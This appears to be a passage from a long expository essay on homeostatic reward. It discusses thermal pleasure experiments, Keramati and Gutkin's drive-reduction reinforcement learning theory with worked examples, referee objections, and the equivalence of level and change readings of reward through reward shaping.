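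Suppose a person at 37 °C learns that the room will soon become very cold. If the setpoint moves up to 37.5 °C, the person is half a degree too cold, and a warm object should feel pleasant straight away. If the setpoint stays at 37 °C and the brain only predicts the coming error, warming up early may still be worthwhile, but the current error is zero, so the warm object should not feel pleasant yet. Both accounts predict the same preparation, but one could test them by asking people to rate how the warm object feels before the room cools.

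Other shifts are slower. According to *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception*, core temperature falls by about 1 °C at night and is lowest at about four in the morning, partly because the thresholds for sweating and for widening the blood vessels change. Hibernating mammals keep their temperature low but stable for long periods. In 1984 John Davison and colleagues reported that pregnancy lowers the blood concentration at which women become thirsty by about 10 milliosmoles per kilogram, from a normal level of about 285. *Fatness and fitness*, an evolutionary model of fat storage, predicts that the level of reserves below which an animal tries to gain more varies with the season and the food supply.

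A zero point can move without being arbitrary. Pregnancy lowers the threshold for thirst, so a pregnant woman drinks at a blood concentration that would not have made her thirsty before. The threshold has a definite value at each moment, and moving it changes what she does. The zero of a reward scale in an unending task is arbitrary, by contrast, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged.

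But a definite value at each moment isn't enough, because the lake has one too, and it also matters what moves the zero. In pregnancy the woman's own body changes the threshold for thirst, whereas the lake's level is changed by the river. Fat reserves are a mixed case, since the food supply may influence the level an animal defends, but the animal still has to respond to that supply. Pregnancy also provides the separate evidence of a shift that the ponderostat lacked, because the threshold for releasing the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water falls along with the threshold for thirst.

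It is uncertain whether comfort follows the daily rhythm. *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception* summarises a review that found only 21 studies of the question. Some showed that people prefer warmer rooms in the late afternoon, when core temperature is near its peak, but at least four contradicted this. Differences in lighting may explain the conflict, because bright light shifts the body's clock, but few of the studies reported their lighting.

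### Thermal pleasure while core temperature stays put

Since about 2011 the building scientists Richard de Dear and Thomas Parkinson, who study comfort in offices and homes, have argued that people with a normal core temperature can get a good deal of pleasure from warmth or coolness. If they are right, this pleasure does not depend on an error in core temperature. In *spatial alliesthesia*, warming or cooling one part of the body feels pleasant when it corrects a slight chill or excess warmth across the skin as a whole. In *temporal alliesthesia*, the pleasure comes from a change over time, such as the end of a cold draught.

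The experiment in *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception* tested the second kind. Fourteen people sat in a room at about 27 °C while a fan blew on the back of the neck at 2.7 to 3 metres a second, in four bouts with pauses between them. They rated their thermal pleasure every minute from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant), and sensors recorded skin temperature at 16 places. The averages for the seven women over the last two bouts show the effect most clearly:

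| Moment | Mean skin temperature (°C) | Change per minute (°C) | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, no fan | 32.74 | 0.00 | +0.29 |
| Third minute of fan | 32.39 | −0.06 | −1.36 |
| Fifth minute of fan | 32.32 | −0.02 | −1.57 |
| First minute after fan | 32.43 | +0.11 | +0.79 |
| Fifth minute after fan | 32.61 | +0.02 | −0.07 |

Skin temperature was almost the same in the third minute of the draught as in the first minute after it, but the rating went from clearly unpleasant to mildly pleasant. The pleasure then faded as the skin returned towards its original temperature. If pleasure depended only on skin temperature, the women should have felt better in the fifth minute after the fan stopped than in the first.

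The idea that feelings follow changes in skin temperature doesn't fit all of the figures either. The women liked the draught least in its fifth minute, when their skin had nearly stopped cooling. Their displeasure seems to have followed how cold they were, and their pleasure how fast they were recovering.

The seven men, by contrast, gave the fan an average rating of +0.71 in its fifth minute, which rose to +1.21 when it stopped. By a standard comfort formula the room was slightly warm, so people who lose heat less easily could have welcomed a breeze. People in the same room can rate the same draught on opposite sides of zero, and an average over everyone (about −0.4) would hide this.

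The cause is uncertain. The experimenters did not measure core temperature, although a few minutes of moving air at 27 °C probably changed it very little. The end of a draught is also a relief, and Plato would have said that the women were comparing grey with black. The study's statistical model doesn't rule this out. In the model, pleasure ratings rose fastest when people's ratings of how hot or cold they felt were moving fastest towards neutral, but both sets of ratings came from the same questionnaire.

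In *Perception of Thermal Comfort during Skin Cooling and Heating*, Mekjavic, Yogev and Ciuha (2021) had twelve people lie in a suit lined with water tubes while the water went from 27 to 42 °C and back three times, at 1.2 °C a minute. The participants said when they started or stopped feeling comfortable. On average, they were comfortable between 30.0 and 35.1 °C while the water was warming, and between 35.4 and 38.7 °C while it was cooling. Ear thermometer readings before and after each trial showed no change in core temperature.

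The two ranges don't overlap. Water at 33 °C was comfortable as the bath warmed and too cold as it cooled. Skin temperature lags behind water temperature, but this can't explain the difference, because the lag makes skin colder during warming than during cooling, so people were comfortable with the colder skin. The ratings ran only from "comfortable" to "very uncomfortable", so they show where discomfort ended but not whether anyone felt pleasure.

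The error signal could therefore be how far the skin is from a neutral temperature, combined with the direction in which its temperature is changing. Nerves can detect such changes, since Romanovsky notes that most temperature sensors in the skin fire strongly while the temperature is changing and quickly adapt once it is stable. The error signal could also be heat flow. In *The Response of Human Thermal Sensation and Its Prediction to Temperature Step-Change*, 12 men moved between a cool room, at 12 to 17 °C, and one at 22 °C. After they entered the warmer room, their sensation of warmth peaked after four to eight minutes and then fell, while their skin temperature rose without overshooting. Heat loss from the skin predicted their sensations better than skin temperature did. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Exercise Thermal Sensation*, predicted how warm 16 people felt before, during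 and after walking on a treadmill more accurately from changes in bodily measurements than from the measurements themselves. Both studies predicted how warm people felt, which may differ from how much they liked it.

A defender of Cabanac could say that these pleasures still help regulate core temperature, because a cold neck may be an early sign of a cold core. But the zero point would then depend on more than the skin's present temperature. People in the water suit called the temperature neutral at about 30 °C when it was rising and about 36 °C when it was falling, even though their core temperature stayed the same, so no single skin temperature was neutral.

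## Reward as the reduction of drive, 2011–2014

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin assumed that the body has a setpoint for each regulated quantity, without trying to settle whether it does, and worked out what an animal would learn if its rewards depended on those setpoints. In most reinforcement learning, the programmer fixes the reward in advance, so a food pellet might always be worth +1. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin objected that a pellet is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one, and calculated its worth from the state of the rat's body. In their 2014 paper, they kept this definition and added simulations of several animal experiments.

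### From the state of the body to a reward

The theory describes the body by a list, H, of regulated quantities such as temperature, glucose and water. A second list, H*, contains their setpoints. If h is one of the quantities and h* is its setpoint, the drive is

D(H) = (Σ|h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Drive is the mth root of a sum with one term for each quantity. Each term is the quantity's distance from its setpoint, whether above or below, raised to the power n. Drive is 0 when every quantity is at its setpoint and positive otherwise. The theorist chooses n and m, with n greater than m and m greater than 1.

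An outcome, K, is the list of amounts by which a meal, a drink or some other event changes each quantity. It moves the body from H to H + K, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose that n is 4, m is 2 and the animal has only one need, a food deficit of 10 units. Its drive is the square root of 10⁴, which is 100. With a single need, these values of n and m make drive the square of the distance from the setpoint. The table shows what meals of different sizes are worth to this animal, and what one more unit of food would be worth after each meal.

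| Meal | State afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward for the meal | Reward for one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | deficit of 6 | 36 | 64 | 11 |
| 10 | at the setpoint | 0 | 100 | −1 |
| 20 | surplus of 10 | 100 | 0 | −21 |
| 25 | surplus of 15 | 225 | −125 | −31 |

The next bite stops being rewarding at the setpoint, but the meal as a whole has a negative reward only if it is more than twice the deficit. With a deficit of 10 units, an animal that decides bite by bite should stop after 10 units, but one that has to take or leave a fixed portion should accept anything under 20. So the theory has a definite zero, but its location depends on whether reward is calculated for each bite or for the whole meal.

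The negative numbers in the last column, such as the −1, can't be read as even mild disgust without further evidence. Berridge's full rats showed less pleasure at sweet tastes but no more aversion to them. This doesn't refute the theory, because reward here is a number used for learning and need not match the rats' facial expressions.

If K is small, the reward in this example is approximately 2 × (h* − h) × K, or twice the deficit times the size of the outcome. This has the same form as the illustrative formula for Cabanac's hand baths. Keramati and Gutkin point out that several earlier models had assumed that reward is proportional to deprivation times amount, and that their definition reduces to this for small outcomes. The two differ for large outcomes. The product formula gives 200 for the meal of 10 units and 400 for the meal of 20, whereas the reduction in drive gives 100 and 0. An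 experimenter could test which is right by offering a slightly deprived animal larger and larger portions that it must take whole.

Adding a constant to drive changes none of these rewards, because the constant cancels when one drive is subtracted from the other. The definition of reward therefore requires drive to be lowest at the setpoint, but not to be 0 there.

Keramati and Gutkin use a different rule for habits in their 2011 paper. In their model, a habit stores how valuable an action has been but not what it produces, so an animal that becomes hungrier cannot pick out the habits that lead to food. As an approximate solution, they multiply the stored value of every habit by the ratio of the new drive to the drive during training. If a deficit grows from 5 to 10, drive rises from 25 to 100 and every habit becomes four times as strong, including habits of seeking water. This is close to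 Hull's idea that drive multiplies habit, and like Hull's formula, it depends on where zero drive is set. If we added 100 to both drives, the ratio would be 200 to 125, and habits would become only 1.6 times as strong.

### What follows from the shape of drive

When n > m > 1 and the animal remains below its setpoints, the definition has four consequences that Keramati and Gutkin compare with animal behaviour.

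Larger doses are more rewarding, as the first two meals in the table show. A given dose is also more rewarding to a more deprived animal. One unit of food gives a reward of 3 at a deficit of 2 (4 − 1) and 19 at a deficit of 10 (100 − 81). The evidence for both effects comes from experiments in which rats must press a lever more times for each successive reward. They persist for longer before giving up when the rewards are larger, and when they are hungrier.

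The effect of deprivation requires n to be greater than m. If n and m were both 2, drive would be the straight-line distance from the setpoint, and for a single need each unit of food would earn a reward of 1 at any level of hunger.

The third consequence is aversion to risk. At a deficit of 10, a guaranteed 5 units of food is worth 75. A gamble with equal chances of 10 units and nothing supplies the same amount of food on average, but it is worth 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 50. In a simulation with two compartments that supplied the same average energy, the agent learned to prefer the one where the supply varied less.

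The same curve makes the agent cautious about losses. At a deficit of 10, losing 1 unit for certain has a reward of −21, while an even chance of losing 2 units or nothing averages −22, so the agent takes the certain loss. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people tend to gamble in such cases. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their drive function doesn't produce this difference between gains and losses and suggest that a more general function might.

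The fourth consequence is that needs compete, provided m is greater than 1. If an animal has no other need, relieving 1 unit of a deficit of 2 gives a reward of 3. If it also has a deficit of 3 in something else, drive falls from √(2⁴ + 3⁴), about 9.85, to √(1⁴ + 3⁴), about 9.06, and the reward is only about 0.79. Food is therefore worth less to an animal that is also very thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which thirst weakened responses for food and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus. They also mention that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, but they say elsewhere that the theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated quantity, so this example doesn't really fit.

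(Readers who consult the papers will find some inconsistencies. The 2014 paper prints the inequality for competition with the wrong sign, and the 2011 paper gives the condition on the powers as m > n > 2, which doesn't fit its own formula. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, swap the letters, so that m is the power and n the root.)

Competition between needs can shrink the reward for relieving one of them, but cannot make it negative. When an outcome helps one need and harms another, though, the sign of its reward can depend on the units used to measure each need. Suppose that a salty snack cuts a hunger deficit from 2 to 1 and raises a thirst deficit from 3 to 3.1. Its reward is about +0.19. If we measured thirst in units half as large, with the same setpoints, the snack would raise the thirst deficit from 6 to 6.2, and its reward would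 be about −2.2.

A real animal presumably trades off hunger against thirst at some fixed rate, which one could try to infer from its choices, but the drive formula doesn't specify that rate. Setpoints alone therefore determine the sign of reward only when an outcome affects a single need, or when it moves all the needs it affects closer to their setpoints or all of them further away.

### Warming up before the cold

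Hull's theory could not easily explain why animals act before they have any deficit. The 2014 paper discusses an experiment published by Mansfield and Cunningham in 1980, in which rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature. On the first day the rats' temperature fell markedly in the two hours after the injection, but over eight days this fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had evidently learned to produce extra heat at the cue. After four days without alcohol this response had weakened, and the next injection again had a larger cooling effect.

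A rat at normal temperature that heats itself up increases its drive, which the theory counts as a punishment. Keramati and Gutkin use a simplified example to explain why this can still be worthwhile. An animal at its setpoint perceives a cue that predicts cold. It can shiver and warm up by some amount, then the cold lowers its temperature, and then it returns to normal. If the cold lowers its temperature by 2 degrees and drive is the square of the difference from the setpoint, the rewards are as follows.

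| Response to the cue | Warming up | Cold arrives | Return to normal | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −4 | +4 | −0.36 |
| Warm up by 1 degree | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.19 |

Both rows add up to 0 without discounting. Discounting makes the later rewards count for less, and the animal then does better to be 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold than to be 2 degrees too cold. In general, if the discount factor is close to 1, the best response is to warm up by about half the expected fall.

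The result also depends on the shape of the drive function. If drive were just the distance from the setpoint, doing nothing would total −0.18 and warming up −0.19, so the animal should wait. Shivering early is better only because squaring the error makes one large deviation worse than two small ones.

In their simulation of the alcohol experiment, Keramati and Gutkin gave an agent two options at the cue, a heating response or doing nothing. The agent learned to choose heating, and its temperature rose above the setpoint when they left out the alcohol. The setpoint did not change, whereas in Sterling's allostasis it would have risen at the cue. They add that their agents could learn any action that helps, such as pressing a lever for heat when a cue predicts cold. They read allostasis as allowing only reflexes to respond in advance.

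One of the paper's referees thought this explanation only reinvented *incentive salience*, Berridge's theory of how cues become wanted. In the mathematical version of that theory, an animal learns a cue's value in some reference state, and its current need then multiplies that value. Keramati and Gutkin replied that a rat has a normal temperature when the cue appears, so it has no current need that could amplify the value of raising its temperature. Their reply works against that equation, but less clearly against Berridge's broader idea that learned cues can motivate an animal without any deficit.

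### Taste as an estimate

So far the reward for a meal has depended on what the meal does to the body. But digestion can take hours, and an animal would struggle to connect such a late benefit with the action that produced it. Dopamine neurons, which many researchers think carry the prediction error, respond to unexpected food at once. Hull's two older difficulties, with saccharin and with food put straight into the stomach, also apply.

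Keramati and Gutkin deal with all four by assuming that taste, smell and other sensations give the animal an estimate, K̂, of what the food will do. The reward uses the estimate:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body still changes by K, the true amount. Cabanac's experiments had already suggested that pleasure is a prediction of benefit, and this equation includes that prediction explicitly.

If the animal again has a deficit of 10, and each sip of sugar water contains 1 unit of energy and tastes as though it does, successive sips give rewards of 19, 17, 15 and so on as the deficit shrinks. A sip of saccharin that tastes the same also gives a reward of 19, but it leaves the deficit at 10, so the next sip gives 19 as well. Food delivered through a stomach tube reduces the deficit but has no taste, so K̂ is 0 and the reward is 0.

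This explains why saccharin can be reinforcing, but not whether it should remain so. If animals learn their estimates from experience, they should discover that saccharin doesn't feed them and lose interest. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence from Jeff Beeler and colleagues that taste without nutrition does not stay reinforcing. Sheffield and Roby, however, had argued that hungry rats keep responding to saccharin. Keramati and Gutkin allow the estimate to come from either learning or evolution, which makes the theory compatible with both results. To test the theory, one would have to establish separately which tastes an animal can re-evaluate.

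There is good evidence that animals can learn such estimates. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) gave thirsty mice two flavoured solutions. Each lick of one triggered an infusion of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other triggered an equal infusion of salt solution. Afterwards the mice strongly preferred the flavour paired with water, even when neither triggered an infusion. In another version, the mice could drink for only ten minutes, before much water had reached the blood. The experimenters then silenced dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, for the rest of the hour, and the mice did not learn the preference. The delayed effect on the body evidently taught them the value of the flavour.

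*A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors* reports a similar result with glucose. Silencing the dopamine neurons stopped mice from learning to prefer a flavour paired with glucose, but they still learned to avoid a flavour in a separate test. This is a difficulty for a theory in which both kinds of learning depend on a single signed number.

Salt provides another test, because lithium chloride tastes much like table salt to a rodent but does not correct a sodium deficiency. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) adjusted simulated agents to match rodents' sodium-seeking. The agents then reproduced how the animals' responses to sodium, lithium and potassium salts varied with taste and with sodium deficiency.

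Keramati and Gutkin's treatment of stomach feeding is less convincing. In Miller and Kessen's 1952 experiment, rats fed milk through a stomach tube did learn, though more slowly than rats that drank it. Keramati and Gutkin cite the experiment as evidence that food through a tube doesn't motivate rats, but if K̂ were 0 for the tube, the rats shouldn't have learned at all.

Holman's work suggests how to repair this. Sclafani (2016), in *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning*, describes experiments in which Holman let rats press a bar to feed themselves through a tube. They pressed for cold food that passed through the nose and throat, where they could feel the cold. They were much less likely to press for warm food, or for food through a tube that bypassed the throat. The few that did seemed to lick and gnaw the bar as if eating it, and when Holman used a retractable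 bar that was hard to lick, the rats did not press. They pressed again when he paired the stomach feeding with weak saccharin, which was not enough on its own to make them press. Food in the stomach seems to increase the value of whatever the animal senses in its mouth at the time, and perhaps Miller and Kessen's rats had some such sensation.

Even in the gut, the animal seems to respond to a sign of nutrition rather than to energy itself. Sclafani reports that hungry mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with infusions of a glucose-like substance that provides no energy, but not one paired with fructose, which does. Sclafani attributes this to an intestinal sensor that binds glucose but not fructose. On Keramati and Gutkin's theory, one could treat this sensor as a second source of K̂ that, like taste, can be wrong.

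Sclafani's laboratory also found that rats with unlimited food developed a 96% preference for a flavour paired with infusions of a starch-derived carbohydrate. Under the theory, extra energy should not be rewarding at the setpoint, so this result is a problem. It is not decisive, because rats with unlimited food still get hungry between meals and may have learned the flavour's value then.

### Water by mouth or by fistula

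The 2014 paper applies the estimate in most detail to an experiment that David McFarland published in 1969. McFarland trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for water to drink. He then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. Pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and sent the same amount directly into the stomach in the other, through a *fistula*, a surgically made opening.

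Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The birds that received water by mouth switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed and stopped. The birds with the fistula never switched to the yellow key, although pecking it would have relieved their thirst.

In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the agent learns how likely each key is to produce water and estimates how much that water would reduce its drive. The agent pecks more for water by mouth while it is discovering what the yellow key does, and less as its body approaches the setpoint. An advantage of the theory is that it explains both changes, whereas a standard reinforcement learning model would explain only the increase and a simple thermostat-like model only the decrease.

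The fistula result is less impressive because it follows from an assumption that Keramati and Gutkin built into the model. They set the estimate equal to the true amount for water by mouth and to 0 for water by fistula. An agent that perceives no benefit from pecking a key will stop pecking it. The simulation shows that the assumption is enough to produce the birds' behaviour, but the assumption needs independent evidence, such as Holman's results with rats.

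McFarland also varied the proportion of water that different groups received by each route, and found that the total amount determined when they stopped responding. The simulation reproduces this because the state of the body changes by the true amount of water, however much of it the agent tastes. Suppose the deficit is 10 and each peck supplies 1 unit. If the agent tastes all of the water, the reward for the first peck is 100 − 9², or 19. If it tastes only half, the reward is 100 − 9.5², or 9.75, so it pecks more slowly but stops at the same setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals will reach satiety sooner when more of the water comes by mouth.

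Milk doesn't seem to follow this rule. In rat experiments by Berkun, Kessen and Miller, milk was more filling when the rats drank it than when they received it by tube, so taste or swallowing must contribute to satiety as well as to reward.

Timing is another problem. In the simulation, each drink changes the internal state immediately. In Grove and colleagues' mice, dopamine neurons began responding to rehydration about ten minutes after the mice started drinking, which is consistent with the time water takes to reach the blood. If h were the concentration of the blood, an animal that followed the equations would keep drinking for those ten minutes and take far too much. For the theory to work, h must include water that the animal has swallowed but not yet absorbed. That is reasonable, but it makes h partly an estimate, so an animal can be wrong about how far it is from its setpoint.

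### The referees' objections

The journal *eLife* rejected the first version of the 2014 paper, then accepted a thoroughly rewritten one after an appeal. It published the referees' reports together with the replies.

One referee, who introduced himself as the originator of the free-energy principle, found it "a little self-evident" that one could apply reinforcement learning to homeostasis. His more serious criticism concerned the powers n and m. Keramati and Gutkin present the theory as an account of what an animal *ought* to do to stay stable, but if the theorist can choose the powers freely, no behaviour is uniquely best. In the shivering example, the animal should shiver early if the error is squared and wait if it isn't.

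In the revised paper, Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution set these values. They also propose that drive is equivalent to *surprise*, a measure of how improbable it is to find the animal in a given state. A drive equal to the square of the error, for example, would correspond to a bell-shaped distribution of states around the setpoint. In principle, someone could then measure the shape of drive from how often healthy animals are found in each state, but the paper does not do this. Frequency is also a doubtful guide, because an animal that lives through a long famine is often hungry without being better off for it.

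Another referee called the distance from a setpoint in a "homeostatic space" a "convenient fiction" and doubted that anyone could falsify the theory, given its adjustable numbers. The reply was that temperature and glucose are measurable, and that the numbers had been fitted to the first part of each experiment and then used unchanged for the rest. In the alcohol experiment, the model was fitted to the eight training days and then used to predict what happened when the alcohol stopped and started again. This does test the theory, but the test is easy to pass, because almost any model of learning would predict that the heating response weakens when the cue no longer signals alcohol.

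They also listed further predictions, some of them more demanding. In one, an animal has been pressing a lever for 1 gram of food and the amount suddenly drops to 0.125 grams. The agent waits its usual interval, presses, and gets much less than it expected. It then has to press several more times in quick succession to get back to the setpoint, before settling into a steady rate higher than the original. A model that simply responds whenever the body falls below a threshold would go straight to the higher rate without the burst.

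The same referee objected that the theory treats all paths through the space of bodily states as possible, although an animal that reaches 45 °C will die and can't learn from it. Keramati and Gutkin answered with a simulation in which an agent starts 30 units from its setpoint without knowing which direction is better. At first it moves up or down at random. A long run of moves in one direction is unlikely (ten in a row has a probability of about one in a thousand), and punishment makes the agent less likely to repeat any move away from the setpoint. In 100,000 simulated agents making 1,500 moves each, the largest deviation was 61 units. This shows that the agents don't wander off indefinitely. Whether they would have survived depends on how many degrees a unit represents, which the simulation doesn't specify. If deviations above 40 units were fatal, at least one agent would have died.

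In the second round of review, a referee pointed out that the paper's central proof, that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are equivalent, holds only because of how the theory defines reward. The authors accepted this and added "Within this framework" to the abstract.

### Food that stays rewarding past the setpoint

The editors had raised the most obvious objection before the referees did. People overeat and take drugs, so much of what they find rewarding moves them away from any healthy setpoint.

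Taste as an estimate can't explain this. It explains why a hungry animal drinks saccharin, but an animal at its setpoint has no deficit for the estimated food to repair. If a cake tastes more nourishing than it is, the equation makes it *more* punishing to someone who is already full. Keramati and Gutkin therefore responded to the editors with a section on overeating, in which they add a term, T, to the reward for very palatable food:

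r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

For ordinary food, T is 0. Suppose that T is 6 for cake, each bite supplies 1 unit, and drive is the square of the error. At the setpoint, the next bite gives a reward of −1 + 6 = 5. The three bites after that would give 3, 1 and −1, so the eater stops 3 units above the setpoint. In the simulations, agents that began with a deficit of 50 settled at the setpoint if they had ordinary food and above it if they had palatable food with the same nutritional content. When both were available, they preferred the palatable food and again settled above the setpoint.

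T changes the agent's behavior because the agent earns it for eating cake but not for doing nothing. Adding the same constant to every reward in an unending task would not change its behavior, so if doing nothing also earned an extra 6, the agent would go back to stopping at the setpoint.

Keramati and Gutkin show that, when drive is the square of the error, T has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), which is 3 units in the example. The same effect arises if the setpoint stays fixed but the animal underestimates its internal state by 3 units, so that it acts hungrier than it is. These explanations describe different processes in the animal but produce identical rewards and therefore identical choices. Watching an animal eat would not reveal whether its setpoint had moved, it had misjudged how full it was, or it simply liked the food.

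It makes more sense to say that the body has one setpoint for energy and that some foods carry a reward of their own than to say that all reward still comes from a setpoint. In the first rewriting, the raised setpoint depends on the food. With cake and plain bread on the same table, the eater would need one energy setpoint for the bread and another, 3 units higher, for the cake. If the cake had half as many calories per bite, the difference would be 6 units. For a sweetener with no calories, K is 0 and the formula requires dividing by zero, while the original equation gives a reward of T for every sip, however full or hungry the animal is.

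Keramati and Gutkin come close to saying this. They introduced T because of evidence that opioids and dopamine can keep animals eating palatable food after their energy needs are met, and they describe the term as independent of drive. They also list social rewards and novelty as cases that the theory does not yet cover, since nobody has identified a regulated quantity for them. Adding T therefore means accepting that some reward has no setpoint. With T in the equation, eating cake becomes neutral at a surplus above the energy setpoint, and the size of that surplus depends on how much the eater likes cake.

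## Whether reward follows the level of need or its change, 2013–2025

Apart from the bonus for palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin's agents earn reward only when drive falls. An agent whose drive stays the same earns nothing, whether it is starving or has everything it needs. Other researchers penalise the agent for its level of drive. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues define reward as the fall in drive, then describe a version of the theory from control engineering in which the agent minimises drive directly. The simulated foragers in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) minimise a combination of homeostatic errors and the effort of moving.

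These two ways of scoring correspond to the change and level readings of valence. If D₀ is the drive now and D₁ the drive one step later, the reward for that step is D₀ − D₁ on the change reading and −D₁ on the level reading. On the change reading, the reward is zero when the drive stays the same. On the level reading, it is zero only at the setpoint and negative everywhere else.

| Situation | Drive | Change reading | Level reading |
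|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hunger | 4, then 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Growing hunger | 4, then 6 | −2 | −6 |
| Partial relief | 4, then 2 | +2 | −2 |
| Rest at the setpoint | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steady hunger is a problem for the change reading, because hardly anyone would describe an hour of it as neutral. One reply is that hunger is never quite steady, because the body keeps using energy and drive keeps slowly rising. But then the badness of the hour would depend only on how much drive rose, so an hour in which it went from 100 to 101 would be no worse than one in which it went from 0 to 1.

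The level reading has trouble explaining relief because it has no positive values. Cabanac's chilled subjects rated warm water as pleasant, not just less unpleasant. Adding 5 to every value would give partial relief a score of +3, but it would also give rest at the setpoint +5, and Cabanac reported that pleasure fades towards indifference at normal temperature. Without the added 5, both readings give 0 at the setpoint, which fits that finding.

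The women's responses in the fan experiment don't fit either reading, since their displeasure seemed to follow the level of cold, while their pleasure seemed to follow the speed of recovery.

### Why both rewards lead to the same behaviour

One might hope to settle the matter by watching what animals do. For an animal that discounts the future, this is impossible if its behaviour is the best possible under either reward. Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at successive steps. On the change reading, the discounted total is

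R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice, first with a minus sign and then with a plus sign and one more factor of γ. Collecting the two terms for each drive gives

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its starting drive, D₀. The last bracket is the discounted sum of later drives. On the level reading, total reward is the negative of this sum. Since 1 − γ is positive, whatever behaviour minimises the sum also maximises R.

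Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint. It also holds for paths that never end, as long as drive stays bounded. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) derives the same result in continuous time, with the natural logarithm of γ in place of −(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, these are −0.105 and −0.1.

Suppose an animal starts with a drive of 4. It can recover at once, recover one step later, or let its drive rise to 10 before recovering.

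| Drive at each step | Change, γ = 0.9 | Level, γ = 0.9 | Change, γ = 1 | Level, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, … | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 0, … | 3.6 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| 4, 10, 0, … | 3 | −10 | 4 | −10 |

With γ = 0.9, the paths rank in the same order under both readings. With γ = 1, which means no discounting, all three paths score 4 under the change reading, because only the start and the end count. Under the level reading, the quick recovery still scores highest.

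Keramati and Gutkin illustrate the role of discounting with an hour's walk in the hills, in which height stands for drive. A walker who cares more about being low in the near future should go straight down, stay in the valley as long as possible and climb to the pickup point at the end. They mistakenly add that if every moment counts equally, the summed height depends only on where the walk starts and ends. The net change in height depends only on those two points, but the summed height is still lowest for a walker who spends the hour in the valley.

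The slip matters because Keramati and Gutkin use the argument to explain why animals discount future rewards. An animal that didn't discount, they argue, would have no reason to avoid large deviations as long as it eventually made up for them. The referee who had objected that no animal survives 45 °C called this "bizarre" and thought it more likely that animals discount because the distant future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation. Their argument also depends on reward following the change in need, because an animal whose reward was −D at each step would avoid needless deviations without discounting.

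An animal that didn't discount future reward but still hurried to recover would be evidence for the level reading, but animals do discount, so this test isn't available. Under the change reading, an animal that didn't discount would have no reason to hurry. Ranking policies by their average reward per step wouldn't give it one, because every policy that kept drive within limits would average 0 in the long run, including one that kept the animal permanently hungry.

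One of Keramati and Gutkin's predictions illustrates the difficulty. They expect an animal that must take both a helpful and a harmful outcome to take the helpful one first. Suppose drive starts at 4, the helpful outcome lowers it by 4 and the harmful one raises it by 4. Taking the helpful outcome first gives drives of 4, 0 and 4, while taking the harmful one first gives 4, 8 and 4. With γ = 0.9, the total rewards for these two orders are +0.4 and −0.4 on the change reading, and −3.6 and −11.6 on the level reading. Both readings favour taking the helpful outcome first, so confirming the prediction would support them equally.

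### Reward shaping

This equivalence is an instance of a general result in reinforcement learning. Programmers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn, for example by rewarding it for getting closer to a goal it would rarely reach by chance. With this practice, known as *reward shaping*, the agent may find a way to collect the extra rewards without doing the task.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which extra rewards are safe. The programmer assigns a number Φ, the *potential*, to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional

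γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This addition doesn't change the best policy, whatever potential the programmer picks. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make the agent choose badly in some environment.

The review by Yoshida and colleagues credits a 2024 paper by Yoshida and others with connecting homeostatic reward to this result. The connection is easy to see if the potential is −D. The extra reward is then D₀ − γD₁, and the reward on the change reading splits into two parts:

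D₀ − D₁ = −(1 − γ)D₁ + (D₀ − γD₁)

The first part is the level reading multiplied by a positive number, and the second is a safe shaping reward. For example, when γ is 0.9, an animal that stays at a drive of 4 gets −0.4 from the first part and +0.4 from the second, so steady hunger scores 0 on the change reading.

Reward has to count both rises and falls in drive. If an agent were rewarded for relief but not penalized as its need grew, it could let its drive rise from 0 to 4 and bring it back to 0, gaining 3.6 each time with γ = 0.9. It would then maximize reward by repeatedly starving itself and eating. When the rise is penalized too, the same round trip totals −4 + 3.6 = −0.4, so the agent never gains by going hungry for the sake of relief.

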